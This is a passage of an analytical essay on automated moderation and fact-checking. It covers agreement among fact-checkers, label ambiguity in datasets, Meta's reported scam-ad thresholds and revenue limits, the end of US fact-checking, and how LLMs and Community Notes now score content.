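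By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a contest for programs that check climate claims, warns that kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare. It therefore also reports positive agreement, which ignores the items that neither rater flagged. For the two moderators, positive agreement is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 50%. When one of them saw hate speech, the other agreed only half the time, so the low kappa was not just a result of hate speech being rare.

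Joseph and colleagues' low kappa of 0.124 for their experts' overall verdicts also needs careful reading. It covers only five claims, and 20 of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts". All five experts chose that answer on three of the claims, but because it was so common, kappa treats most of their agreement as chance. The sounder finding is that the experts could not check most of these claims against trials.

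### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Studies of professional fact-checkers seem to contradict each other. Much of the difference comes from how finely a study divides the ratings and who chose the claims.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only one in ten statements had been checked by both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". They gave the same rating to 49 of 77 claims, with a kappa of 0.47, according to the Washington Stand, a conservative news site.

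An earlier draft of Lim's paper had caused a row in 2017 by reporting that 14 of 70 statements got completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that there was no case in which one organisation said "true" and the other "false". Lim had cut each five-step scale in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the cut became opposites. In four cases, for example, PolitiFact had said "mostly false" and the Post had given two Pinocchios. The Post's Glenn Kessler called the line between two and three Pinocchios "fuzzy". That is a fair defence of the fact-checkers, but it also means the middle of the scale is unreliable.

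The strongest evidence that fact-checkers agree comes from Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They used software to find 749 Snopes fact-checks from 2016 to 2022 that matched one by PolitiFact. The ratings differed in 228 cases, or 30.4%. They read all 228 and found only one real contradiction, over whether Ben Carson had called for stripping illegal immigrants of citizenship if they voted. Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship.

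The reasons for the other differences matter to anyone who wants to use the ratings as labels:

- In 98 cases, Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned".
- In 57, the two claims were similar but not the same.
- In 59, the checkers stressed different parts of the claim. Snopes rated a 21% pay raise for Congress false, because salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact called it mostly false, because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.
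- In 13, Snopes had said "unproven" and PolitiFact "false", as with DMX.

The first two groups are not disagreements, which leaves 73 cases, including Carson's, or about one in ten. Most are mild, so Lee and colleagues are right that these two organisations rarely contradict each other.

Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in fact-checks of Trump's presidency. When the Post and PolitiFact rated the same statement, they nearly always agreed that it was false or misleading, but the correlation between their severity ratings was only 0.45. The Pinocchios the Post gave to statements PolitiFact rated "half true" seemed randomly spread. The two agreed so often partly because the Post's database held only statements it had judged false or misleading. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 22.6% were missing from the database. The Post may have overlooked them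 or thought some of them accurate.

In all of these studies, the fact-checkers had chosen the claims. PolitiFact, for example, picks statements that contain a verifiable fact, but a platform can't be so selective. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a platform's problem by using 207 articles that Facebook supplied. Facebook's software had favoured articles that were popular, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article and labelled it true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

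All three checkers gave the same label to 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two checkers picked at random would therefore agree on an article about 63% of the time (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%). Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. The checkers also scored each article's accuracy on a finer scale, and their scores correlated less strongly for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

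This result better shows what a platform would face if it sent suspicious posts to professionals. It overstates how much they would disagree about everything people post, because Facebook's software had picked out doubtful material. Some of the disagreements were also mild, such as between "misleading" and "false".

### What disagreement does to a score

If two professional fact-checkers agree on 63% of articles, a program that perfectly copied one of them would score only 63% against the other. A score of 95% on those articles would be suspect, because the program would have to be predicting one fact-checker's habits.

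Combining several people's labels helps only up to a point. Suppose 60% of competent raters would call a certain post hate speech and 40% would call it merely offensive. If a developer asks three raters at random and takes the majority label, the chance that it is "hate speech" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. A detector that always gave the answer most raters favour would therefore match the label only 65% of the time on posts like this. A second panel of three would agree with the first only 54% of the time.

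With 101 raters, the majority would say "hate speech" about 98% of the time, so the label would be stable, but 40% of raters would still disagree with it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, cites research on a related language task in which disagreement among real raters persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

Crowd workers sorted the posts in the HateXplain dataset into hate speech, offensive and normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 42.6% of all their disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or just offensive. Zuckerberg hoped AI would master this kind of nuance, but people themselves disagree about it. Two detectors were more than 22 points less accurate on posts that raters disputed than on posts they agreed on. Some of that gap is presumably due to the detectors' own errors, and some comes from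 scoring them against a majority vote that could easily have gone the other way.

A decent system can therefore get a low score. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared two chatbots on X with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the professionals' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, but the professionals matched each other only 64.0% of the time. Measured against that rate rather than 100%, the chatbots fell short by about six to ten percentage points instead of 42 to 46.

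Small differences between detectors are also hard to interpret when the material is disputed. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes a test in which 15 LLMs had to choose the same rating as PolitiFact, from six possible ratings, on more than 6,000 claims. The Post's fact-checkers probably wouldn't match PolitiFact's rating on every claim either.

### Accurate stories that did more harm

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) gives evidence that ambiguous items can do more damage than falsehoods, which makes the ambiguity matter more.

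The researchers reasoned that a story's total effect depends on how persuasive it is and how many people see it. They first ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was bad for a person's health lowered that intention, whether or not the story was true. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout, and combined each prediction with the size of the link's audience.

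Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The story about the doctor alone had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did.

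If that estimate is right, a detector that removed every flagged link would have prevented only about 2% of the combined effect (1 part in 47). A perfect detector of falsehoods would have done somewhat better, since fact-checkers don't flag everything that is false, but it would still have allowed the story about the doctor because that story wasn't false.

The estimate has weaknesses. It extrapolates from 130 headlines to 13,206 links and measures people's stated intentions. It covers only links, not the photos, videos and text that users posted directly. The figure of up to 3 million more vaccinated Americans comes from an exploratory analysis and also depends on people having acted on their intentions.

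The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviews other experiments and concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. This is compatible with the Facebook estimate, which the trade site VaccineNation gives as 2.3 percentage points per user, and a small effect adds up over a very large audience.

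A more basic objection is that lowering someone's intention to get vaccinated is not the same as misinforming them. Readers who learned of a real death under investigation had a reason to hesitate, even if a weak one. Two proposed remedies don't depend on a program that can tell true from false. Rand says editors should ask whether a headline is likely to give readers an inaccurate picture, and Allen suggested that platforms first review content from the accounts with the most followers.

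### The labels in CommunityFact

Even carefully built newer datasets have the same difficulty. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) collects 15,992 short claims in five languages from Community Notes that raters on X had found helpful. An LLM extracted each claim from a post and its note. The label was "false" if the note refuted the claim and "true" if the note supported it.

The researchers then audited 361 examples in-house. Every label was consistent with the notes. But the auditors also judged separately whether each claim was true, and they disagreed with the label on 9.7% of the examples, or about 35.

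Singh and colleagues describe three patterns in those cases. In some, the LLM had changed the claim slightly while extracting it, such as by turning "the highest" into "among the highest". In others, the note addressed the surrounding context rather than the claim itself. In the rest, the framing was contested, as in claims about the status of Kashmir, Manchukuo (the state that Japan set up in occupied Manchuria in the 1930s) or Britain's nuclear deterrent. India and Pakistan each govern part of Kashmir and dispute who should govern the rest. "Srinagar is in India" is true if it means that India runs the city, but it is contested as a legal claim. The note's writer and the auditor could each have chosen a reasonable framing and reached opposite labels.

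A better extraction prompt could fix the altered claims, but it couldn't resolve disputes such as the status of Kashmir. Singh and colleagues give no counts for the three patterns, so the share of truly ambiguous claims is below 9.7%. Even so, the share of mismatched labels is large compared with the room left for improvement, since the best system they tested already scored 83.8 out of 100. The dataset also has no label for claims that are partly right, misleading or impossible to verify.

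### Does ambiguity make automation impossible?

One could argue that automation is hopeless because people disagree about what is false, which leaves no right answer for a program to learn.

How often people disagree depends on the material. They disagreed on about one in ten items in Lee and colleagues' matched fact-checks and in CommunityFact. In Allen and colleagues' sample, they disagreed on about half the articles, if any split among the three checkers counts as disagreement.

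The inference from disagreement to "no right answer" is much weaker. There is a right answer when people disagree because someone slipped, and there was one for the DMX rumour three days later. Vague claims often have a right answer for each meaning, and missing context can sometimes be found. The inference holds up best for contested standards and misleading truths, because more evidence would not settle them.

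The argument also depends on the assumption that a program must label every item, and that each label must be true rather than just follow a rule. Human moderators and fact-checkers such as PolitiFact don't meet that standard either, so if ambiguity ruled out automation, it would rule out their work too.

One reply from optimists is that most cases are clear, and that cheap methods work on those. Allen and colleagues asked groups of ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties, to rate the same 207 articles as the professionals, but from only the headline and opening lines. The crowd's ratings distinguished true articles from the rest with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 when the professionals had been unanimous, and 0.74 to 0.78 when they had not. But the vaccine study suggests that the clear cases are not always the ones that matter most.

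A system can also abstain from judging disputed posts and pass them to people. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, 800 clear and 200 disputed, and a detector matches the label on 95% of the clear posts and 55% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 87%. If it judged only the clear posts, its accuracy would be 95%. Some datasets already have labels for "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence", including two of the four in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*.

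The detector has to know which 200 posts are disputed, and that is difficult. Lenz, a vendor that compared leading LLMs on real claims, found that a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether other models would disagree with it. On HateXplain, detectors trained on majority votes were overconfident in their mistakes on disputed posts. A detector that learned each rater's answers separately was less overconfident, but the gap between its accuracy on agreed and disputed posts grew to 28 points. Abstaining also affects the outcome, because a post that nobody has judged usually stays up. Joseph and colleagues propose that the system ask users what they meant, which suits a patient talking to a chatbot but not a platform scanning strangers' posts.

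The third reply is that a procedure can settle the answer when people disagree. The raters in NewsBench may call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Otherwise they must call it true, even when the evidence is ambiguous. A senior expert settles any disagreement. Written rules can improve agreement a good deal. After Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and experts who had not helped to develop the rules reached 0.83. But classifying a source is probably easier than deciding whether a claim is true.

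Labeling by a set procedure also shifts the disagreement to the rules and who writes them. NewsBench's guidelines classify Al Jazeera as state-controlled media, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua. They exempt the BBC and Deutsche Welle as state-funded but editorially independent. Experts can apply that rule consistently, and an AI judge matched their labels almost perfectly. Al Jazeera's editors would presumably dispute the rule itself, and high agreement in applying it doesn't show that it is right.

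## What platforms gain and lose by acting

A platform can have an accurate detector and undisputed labels and still leave most of the bad items up. Whether it acts depends on how much it gains from a correct removal and how much it loses from a mistaken one.

### When removal pays

Suppose a detector estimates that an item breaks a rule with probability *p*. Removing it gains the platform *B* if the detector is right and costs it *C* if the detector is wrong. Leaving it up changes nothing. On average, removal pays when

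*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a platform loses as much from a wrongful removal (*C*) as it gains from a correct one (*B*), it should remove anything that is more than 50% likely to break the rule. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if *C* is 19 times *B*. Suppose the platform bans 100 advertisers who are each 95% likely to be frauds. On average, it removes 95 frauds and 5 honest businesses, so it breaks even when 95*B* = 5*C*, or *C* = 19*B*.

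A high threshold for removing advertisers can let many frauds keep advertising. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being frauds, about 90 of them are frauds, but a platform that requires 95% certainty would remove none of them.

*B* and *C* are the platform's own gains and losses. A person who loses their savings to a scam or has an innocent post removed bears most of the harm. A threshold that suits the platform can therefore be too high or too low for the public.

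Advertisements add another term, because the platform earns money from the bad ones too. Say an ad brings in *r*. If it is a scam, it costs the platform *h* in complaints, legal risk and lost trust. Blocking an honest advertiser loses the income and also costs *a* in goodwill. Then *B* is *h* − *r* and *C* is *r* + *a*, and the threshold becomes

(*r* + *a*) / (*h* + *a*)

With invented amounts of $10 for both *h* and *a*, the threshold would be 50% for an ad that earned nothing and 95% for an ad that earned $9. If the ad earned more than $10, the platform would lose money by removing even an ad it knew was a scam. But if the platform also had to repay victims $90 for each scam ad that earned it $9, the threshold would fall from 95% to 17%.

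Milder actions have lower thresholds. An honest business can provide an identity document in a few minutes, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify asking an advertiser for one. A 95% threshold for bans is therefore hard to judge without knowing what happens to advertisers who score 60% or 90%.

### Scam advertising at Meta

On 6 November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. The story and its sequels won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

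Meta's systems had already flagged many of the advertisers, but the company banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely scammers below that level had to pay more to win ad auctions, an arrangement the company called "penalty bids".

By the rule above, a 95% threshold implies that Meta treated the harm of one wrongful ban as 19 times the benefit of one correct ban. That is only an inference, because Reuters did not report how Meta chose the threshold or whether 95% of the advertisers who scored 95% were frauds. Meta may have feared losing honest customers or wanted the revenue, and the threshold alone is not enough to tell which.

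Meta's revenue limit is stronger evidence. According to Reuters, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Meta had estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk alone earned it $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was about 4% of that income. Such a limit overrides any confidence threshold, because a team that reaches it has to stop even when it is certain an ad is a scam.

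Meta also tolerated more violations from large advertisers. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads, but staff noted that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

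Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. If so, the policy helped users somewhat and cost Meta a little revenue, though users still saw the scam ads that won the auction.

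Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents also include targets for cutting the share of revenue from prohibited ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, a pace that protected Meta's income.

Rarity is a weak excuse here, because banned ads are far more common than the one post in a thousand in the earlier example. Meta calculated that, before Taiwan's government intervened, about 18% of its advertising revenue there came from ads that broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. At that base rate, the detector in the earlier example would have a precision of 95% instead of 8%. A real detector might well do worse, because the 18% is a share of revenue rather than of advertisers, and scammers disguise themselves.

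### What happened when Meta tried harder

The best evidence of what Meta could have done comes from when it put in more effort. In 2024, it had $18.4 billion in revenue from Chinese advertisers, who use its platforms to reach customers abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a dedicated team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

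Then, according to a late 2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and let in new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Mark Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that his instruction was to redouble efforts against scams worldwide. Nothing suggests that Meta's technology got worse in those months.

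Ads from the large Chinese agencies also had special protection. When software flagged one, Meta left it running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention", and it protects honest advertisers from false alarms, but staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. In May 2025 staff examined 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in the previous month, more than three quarters of it through protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million instead. Stone said those numbers weren't final.

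Rob Leathern, a senior director of product management at Facebook until he left in 2020, told Reuters that the levels of abusive advertising were "not defensible". Fortune (2025) reported that he saw a stark tension between revenue growth and harm to consumers.

A large enough penalty can make platforms act. In 2024, Taiwan's regulators ordered platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. Meta's own tests found a smaller immediate drop in scam ads, of up to 29%, in places that required verification. The ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over about a year, and Taiwan had also built an AI scanner and a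 portal for public complaints, so the declines can't be credited to verification alone.

When Taiwan blocked ads, Meta's ad system showed them to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue but moved some of the harm there. Staff concluded that Meta would have to verify advertisers worldwide to stop such advertisers. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, and that Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Checking identities takes hardly any AI, so Meta was not waiting for better detection.

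### Engagement and the responsible-AI team

Ordinary posts earn platforms money indirectly, by keeping people on the site where they see ads. Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, that this affected which machine-learning models Facebook used. The company tested each new model on a small group of users, whether the model ranked posts or caught violations, and discarded it if it reduced likes, comments and shares too much. Hao's account of the process draws on Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineers from 2016 to 2018.

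A detector could fail such a test because it worked well. In 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts get more engagement as they come closer to breaking the rules, so removing or demoting them would reduce activity on Facebook. But in Hao's article, the ideas dropped for this reason are mostly changes to recommendations. A 2017 task force, for instance, proposed suggesting a wider range of groups to users to reduce polarisation. It admitted that some of its ideas were "antigrowth", and most were never adopted.

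Hao's main subject was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built up Facebook's use of machine learning in advertising and the news feed. In 2018 the company put him in charge of a new team, later called Responsible AI, to examine how its algorithms affected society. That August, Donald Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Zuckerberg met Quiñonero, and the team's priority became bias in AI models. Facebook never assigned the team to change recommendations to limit misinformation. A spokesperson said other teams handled that work, and denied that Facebook had chosen the focus on bias to protect growth or prepare for regulation.

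The article's clearest case of an unused detector is one for medical misinformation. A former researcher told Hao that it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Staff under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of public policy, blocked it because it affected conservatives more than liberals, and would allow it only if the researchers removed the difference.

The dispute was over what makes a detector fair. If one group of users posts 300 false medical claims and another group of the same size posts 100, a perfect detector flags 300 posts from the first group and 100 from the second. To flag equal numbers, it must ignore 200 false claims from the first group or wrongly flag 200 true posts from the second. Responsible AI's written guidance allowed unequal flags when one side posted more misinformation, but according to the researcher, Kaplan's staff did not.

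Kaplan's staff had a possible defence. If biased people had labelled the training examples, the detector would also flag one side more often, and flag counts alone can't distinguish that from a real difference in behaviour. Having people of varied politics check a sample of the flags would show which it was. Requiring equal numbers of flags for each side doesn't settle this, and the researcher said it would have left the detector with no effect on the problem.

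Much of this comes from former employees who spoke anonymously. Kaplan's spokesperson denied that there was a pattern and declined to comment on the record about the misinformation models. Hao's broader conclusion, that everything Facebook did came from Zuckerberg's desire for growth, goes further than the evidence. Her own article also gives a technical reason for failure. A model trained to recognise Holocaust denial can't immediately recognise denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar.

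### The end of US fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, but he offered no data. The comparisons between Snopes, PolitiFact and the Washington Post found that fact-checkers rarely contradict one another outright, but they could still share a bias or be biased in which claims they choose to check.

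In the same announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta would change its automated filters to reduce wrongful removals. He said that if the filters wrongly removed just 1% of posts, the mistakes would affect millions of people. Meta would keep scanning for illegal and severe violations, but would wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. It would also require "much higher confidence" before removing anything. He called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

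In terms of the threshold rule, Meta had decided that *C* was larger relative to *B* than its old settings implied. This position is defensible, since most flags are wrong when violations are rare, and Zuckerberg's reasoning was close to the standard criticism of automated moderation.

Free-expression advocates welcomed parts of Meta's change. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had admitted its automated systems made mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of those systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, said the changes closely matched its own recommendations, including its call for fewer false positives.

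Others saw a political decision, including Platformer, which titled its article *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Zuckerberg said he would move moderation teams from California to Texas to reduce concern about bias. Platformer replied that Meta had always had moderators in Texas and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set the policies. Zuckerberg's own stated reasons were also partly political. He described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" and said Meta would work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship.

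Both explanations are probably true. The errors showed a real limit of the software, and the election made removing less an attractive response. Another company could have responded to the same errors by hiring more reviewers or by attaching warnings instead of deleting posts. The concern about speech applies much more to posts than to ads. Blocking an ad for a fake investment scheme doesn't suppress anyone's opinion, so that concern can't explain why Meta needed to be 95% certain before banning a fraudulent advertiser.

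### Whether promising AI served a purpose

Some critics believe that forecasts about AI were useful to platforms whether or not they came true. If a company tells angry politicians that better software is coming, they may wait for it instead of passing a law. In *Busted*, the communication researcher Christian Katzenbach (2019) examined the belief that "AI will fix it" as an internet myth. His *AI will fix this* (2021) treated the turn to AI in governing communication as political and rhetorical as well as technical.

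A forecast can be convenient and sincere at the same time. To show that Facebook used its forecasts to reduce pressure, one would want evidence such as the following:

- Executives were more doubtful in private than in public.
- A legislator or regulator dropped or delayed a measure because of the promise.
- The company didn't spend the money and effort needed to keep the promise.
- Internal planning documents discussed the promise as a way to gain time.

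The timing of the promises is consistent with the claim but is only weak evidence for it. Zuckerberg repeatedly brought up AI in his 2018 testimony, but senators were asking him how he would fix Facebook's problems. In November 2018 he again proposed more AI, this time to find and demote posts that came close to breaking the rules.

Some of Facebook's doubts about AI were public, which partly contradicts the critics. LeCun was openly doubtful about AI and false news within a month of the Senate hearing. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told The New York Times in 2019 that harmful content was "never going to go to zero". A company running a coordinated campaign to oversell AI would hardly have let its top technical people say this to reporters. Facebook also invested in the work, planning extra reviewers in 2018 and assigning more than 150 engineering specialists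 to Schroepfer's effort by 2019.

The planning documents that Reuters obtained come closest to showing a platform using a promise to gain time, although the promise was about identity checks rather than AI. Meta's "playbook" for dealing with governments considering mandatory advertiser verification advised starting a year before the expected rule. Under the plan, staff would offer a voluntary process and ask for time to let it work. After six months they would extend the process to "new and risky" advertisers, and if the government still insisted, they would ask for more time.

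In Japan, Meta's staff repeated the searches that regulators were likely to make in its public library of ads, and deleted the scams they found. Within months a prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Stone told Reuters that deleting the scams removed them from Meta's platforms as well as from the library, and denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

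There is good evidence that by 2024 Meta's staff planned to use voluntary promises to delay rules, but no comparable evidence that the AI forecasts of 2016 to 2018 were meant to do the same. Those forecasts probably made Facebook's position easier for a while, though it would take internal documents from those years to show whether that was their purpose.

Zuckerberg's statements in 2018 and 2025 are also consistent with both readings. In 2018, when Congress wanted him to remove more, he emphasised what AI would soon be able to do. In 2025, when the president-elect objected to moderation, he emphasised AI's mistakes. The cynical reading is that he adjusted his account of the software to please whoever was in power. But by 2025 he had also seen seven more years of errors, and in 2018 he had already said that the tools were not ready.

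### When acting pays

Platforms sometimes have an incentive to act. In 2022 Meta told its staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities and major brands, because those scams upset advertisers and public figures. Victims of other scams had less influence, and the company classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. Pressure after the 2016 election also led Facebook to require, from 2018, that people who bought political ads in the United States prove their identity and address. Leathern, who oversaw this, expected the company to extend the requirement to other advertisers.

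Meta (2026) has since reported that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and closed 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres. It also described new AI systems that look at text, images and context together to detect impersonation. These are substantial efforts, but the 92% doesn't measure recall, the share of all scam ads that Meta caught. Facebook's 99% figure for terrorist content had the same limitation. The 159 million also can't be compared with the 15 billion scam ads a day, because the latter counts how often people saw scam ads.

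Meta also aims to have verified advertisers provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. On its 2024 revenue, the remaining 10% would be about $16 billion. Asked why the goal wasn't 100%, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. That is a stricter measure than share of revenue, because a few large companies can account for most of the revenue.

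Governments have been raising the cost of inaction. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, partly on the basis of Reuters' reporting. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the suit as the first such case by a US state. The complaint includes an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites poor detection of fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and inadequate tools for users to report them. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover,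 or about $9.9 billion on 2024 revenue, roughly ten times what Meta had expected to pay in penalties.

Larger penalties for missed violations can also lead platforms to block many more honest people. If a fine multiplied *B* by ten and *C* stayed the same, a 95% threshold would fall to 66%. That may be acceptable for investment ads, where a wrongly blocked business can submit its documents and return, but for political posts it would give platforms a strong reason to delete anything doubtful. The Commission reduces this risk by asking mainly for better processes, such as advertiser verification and trained reviewers. However, it also asks for effective detection, and a nervous company might respond by blocking too much.

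### Did incentives or capability stop them first?

In American lawsuits over scam ads, Facebook users told an appeals court that Meta "has the capacity" to keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of preventing anyone from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Both can be right, because Meta may be able to remove many scams even if it can't remove all of them.

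A fairer test is to ask how much would have changed if the company had made more effort with the tools it already had. Incentives were the tighter limit if a lot would have changed, and capability was the tighter limit if very little would have.

| Case | What more effort could have done | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese advertisers, 2024–25 | Halved banned ads, then the team closed | Incentives |
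| Suspected scammers below 95% | More bans or identity checks | Incentives |
| Medical misinformation detector | Reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, by one researcher's account | Incentives |
| New conspiracy theories, about 2018–20 | Little until people had labelled enough examples | Capability |
| Live video of the Christchurch attack | Little before someone had identified it | Capability |
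| Filters for minor violations, 2025 | More human review of flags, at a cost | Both |
| Scam reports from Singapore's police | More removals, but only under broader rules | The rules |

The last row comes from 146 examples of scams that Singapore's police sent to Meta. Meta staff found that only 23% broke the company's written policies. The rest, including offers of fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A perfect detector trained on those policies would have let the rest through, though Meta could have rewritten the policies if it had wanted to.

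Incentives tended to limit platforms more than capability did in advertising, where Meta earned money directly from the bad ads and often had strong evidence against the advertiser. Capability was more often the limit for new falsehoods and disputed speech. The table can't show which limit is more common overall, because leaked documents are more likely to reveal unused tools than tools that never worked.

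Better technology can also help a company whose incentives stay the same. If the company bans only advertisers whose fraud score is above 95%, a more accurate detector will put more frauds above that threshold, so the company will ban more of them. The benefit is smaller if the company limits how much revenue it can lose to bans, because a better detector then helps only by using less of that limit on honest advertisers.

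## What language models have changed since 2025

Most of the missed forecasts were about trained detectors, which score a post by its resemblance to old examples. Since 2025, platforms have begun to use LLMs for the same work, and these LLMs can search the web and write out their reasons. If the new systems are different enough, the failures of 2016 to 2023 are weak evidence about what happens next.

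### The case that the old record no longer applies

Each cause of the earlier misses looks weaker than it did. Detectors scored high accuracy by learning proxies, such as the house style of Reuters, while an LLM with search looks for evidence about the claim itself. Some of the best results now come from live platforms instead of old datasets. Drift made detectors less accurate as their training examples aged, but a system that searches can read current news without retraining. People disputed the labels, but Community Notes relies on whether people who usually disagree both find a correction helpful, so nobody has to rule that a claim is false.

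Incentives have also changed, and platforms that used to leave tools unused are adopting LLMs quickly. X let the first AI writer into Community Notes in September 2025. A year later, Community Notes was showing 86% more notes a day, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the people who run the system. At Meta, AI tools already handled half of content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

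Most of this is sound, but it doesn't settle what the new scores measure. X's scores are the best documented, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how X scores a note.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, whichever political camp had more raters would decide which notes appear. X uses matrix factorisation instead, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. The predicted rating that rater *u* gives note *n* is:

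rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is compared with others.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. Their product is large when a rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant.
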